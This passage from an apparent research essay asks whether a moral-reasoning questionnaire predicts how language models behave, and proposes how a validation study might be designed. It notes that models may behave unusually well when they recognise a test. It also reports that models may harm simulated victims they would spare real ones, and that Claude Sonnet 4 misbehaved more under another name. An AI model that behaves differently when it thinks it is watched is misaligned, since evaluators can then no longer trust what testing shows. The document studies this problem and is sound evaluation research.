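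In people, the link between moral reasoning and conduct looks weak partly because researchers often see each person act only once. They can put a model in the same situation thousands of times, which reduces the effect of chance and reveals rare behaviour. A model that does something harmful in 0.3 per cent of runs would usually do nothing harmful in a hundred runs. But repeating one situation precisely measures behaviour only in that situation, so researchers also need to test many different ones.

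Recognising a test is a bigger problem with models than with people. People also behave better when someone is watching, but disciplinary records and restaurant receipts come from ordinary life. Most of the evidence about models comes from staged situations. A model may do things when its victims seem simulated that it wouldn't do to real people, and it may behave unusually well when a situation looks like a test of its conduct.

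A model can also behave differently in different roles. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one of the fictional dilemmas when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Kocielnik and colleagues found that giving models a detailed persona made their questionnaire answers steadier across conversations but did not make their behaviour consistent. People also change between work and home, but a company can give a model a new name, job and instructions in a few lines of text. Jung and colleagues note that it is unclear whether researchers should treat a model as one individual or as a population. A P score from an ordinary chat may therefore not apply to the same model when it works as a programming agent.

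### What a proper study would measure

A validation study would give each model the DIT many times, with the items shuffled and some new stories, while the model played the same roles it would have in later tasks. In separate conversations, the study would then give the model realistic tasks in which doing the right thing made the assigned goal harder to reach. The tasks should cover several kinds of conduct, such as honesty, fairness and respect for limits, with safeguards so that no real person could be hurt.

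The researchers would need to record why a model did no harm, because it might have tried an attack and failed rather than decided against it. They should also record whether it noticed the moral problem without having it pointed out and whether it suspected it was being tested. For the newest models, they might have to compare behavior in staged tasks with records of ordinary use, provided users had agreed to this.

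People should judge at least a sample of the models' behaviour. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, published in 2026, tested a questionnaire designed for models. On one trait related to helpfulness, scores correlated at .53 with other models' ratings of behaviour but at only .18 with people's ratings. Researchers who relied on models as judges would have concluded that the questionnaire worked.

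Finding enough models is harder. Detecting a correlation of .20 reliably would take nearly 200 models, and even a correlation of .50 would take about 30. Many available models are closely related, so they aren't fully independent cases.

Researchers could get round this with an experiment that isn't possible with dental students. They could train copies of one model to give more or less weight to principles, using material unlike either the DIT or the tasks, and see whether conduct changed with the score. The study should also check whether the DIT predicts conduct better than simpler measures, such as a general ability test, a direct question about the act, or the model's behaviour on earlier tasks. If earlier behaviour predicts conduct just as well, there is little reason to use the DIT to predict it.
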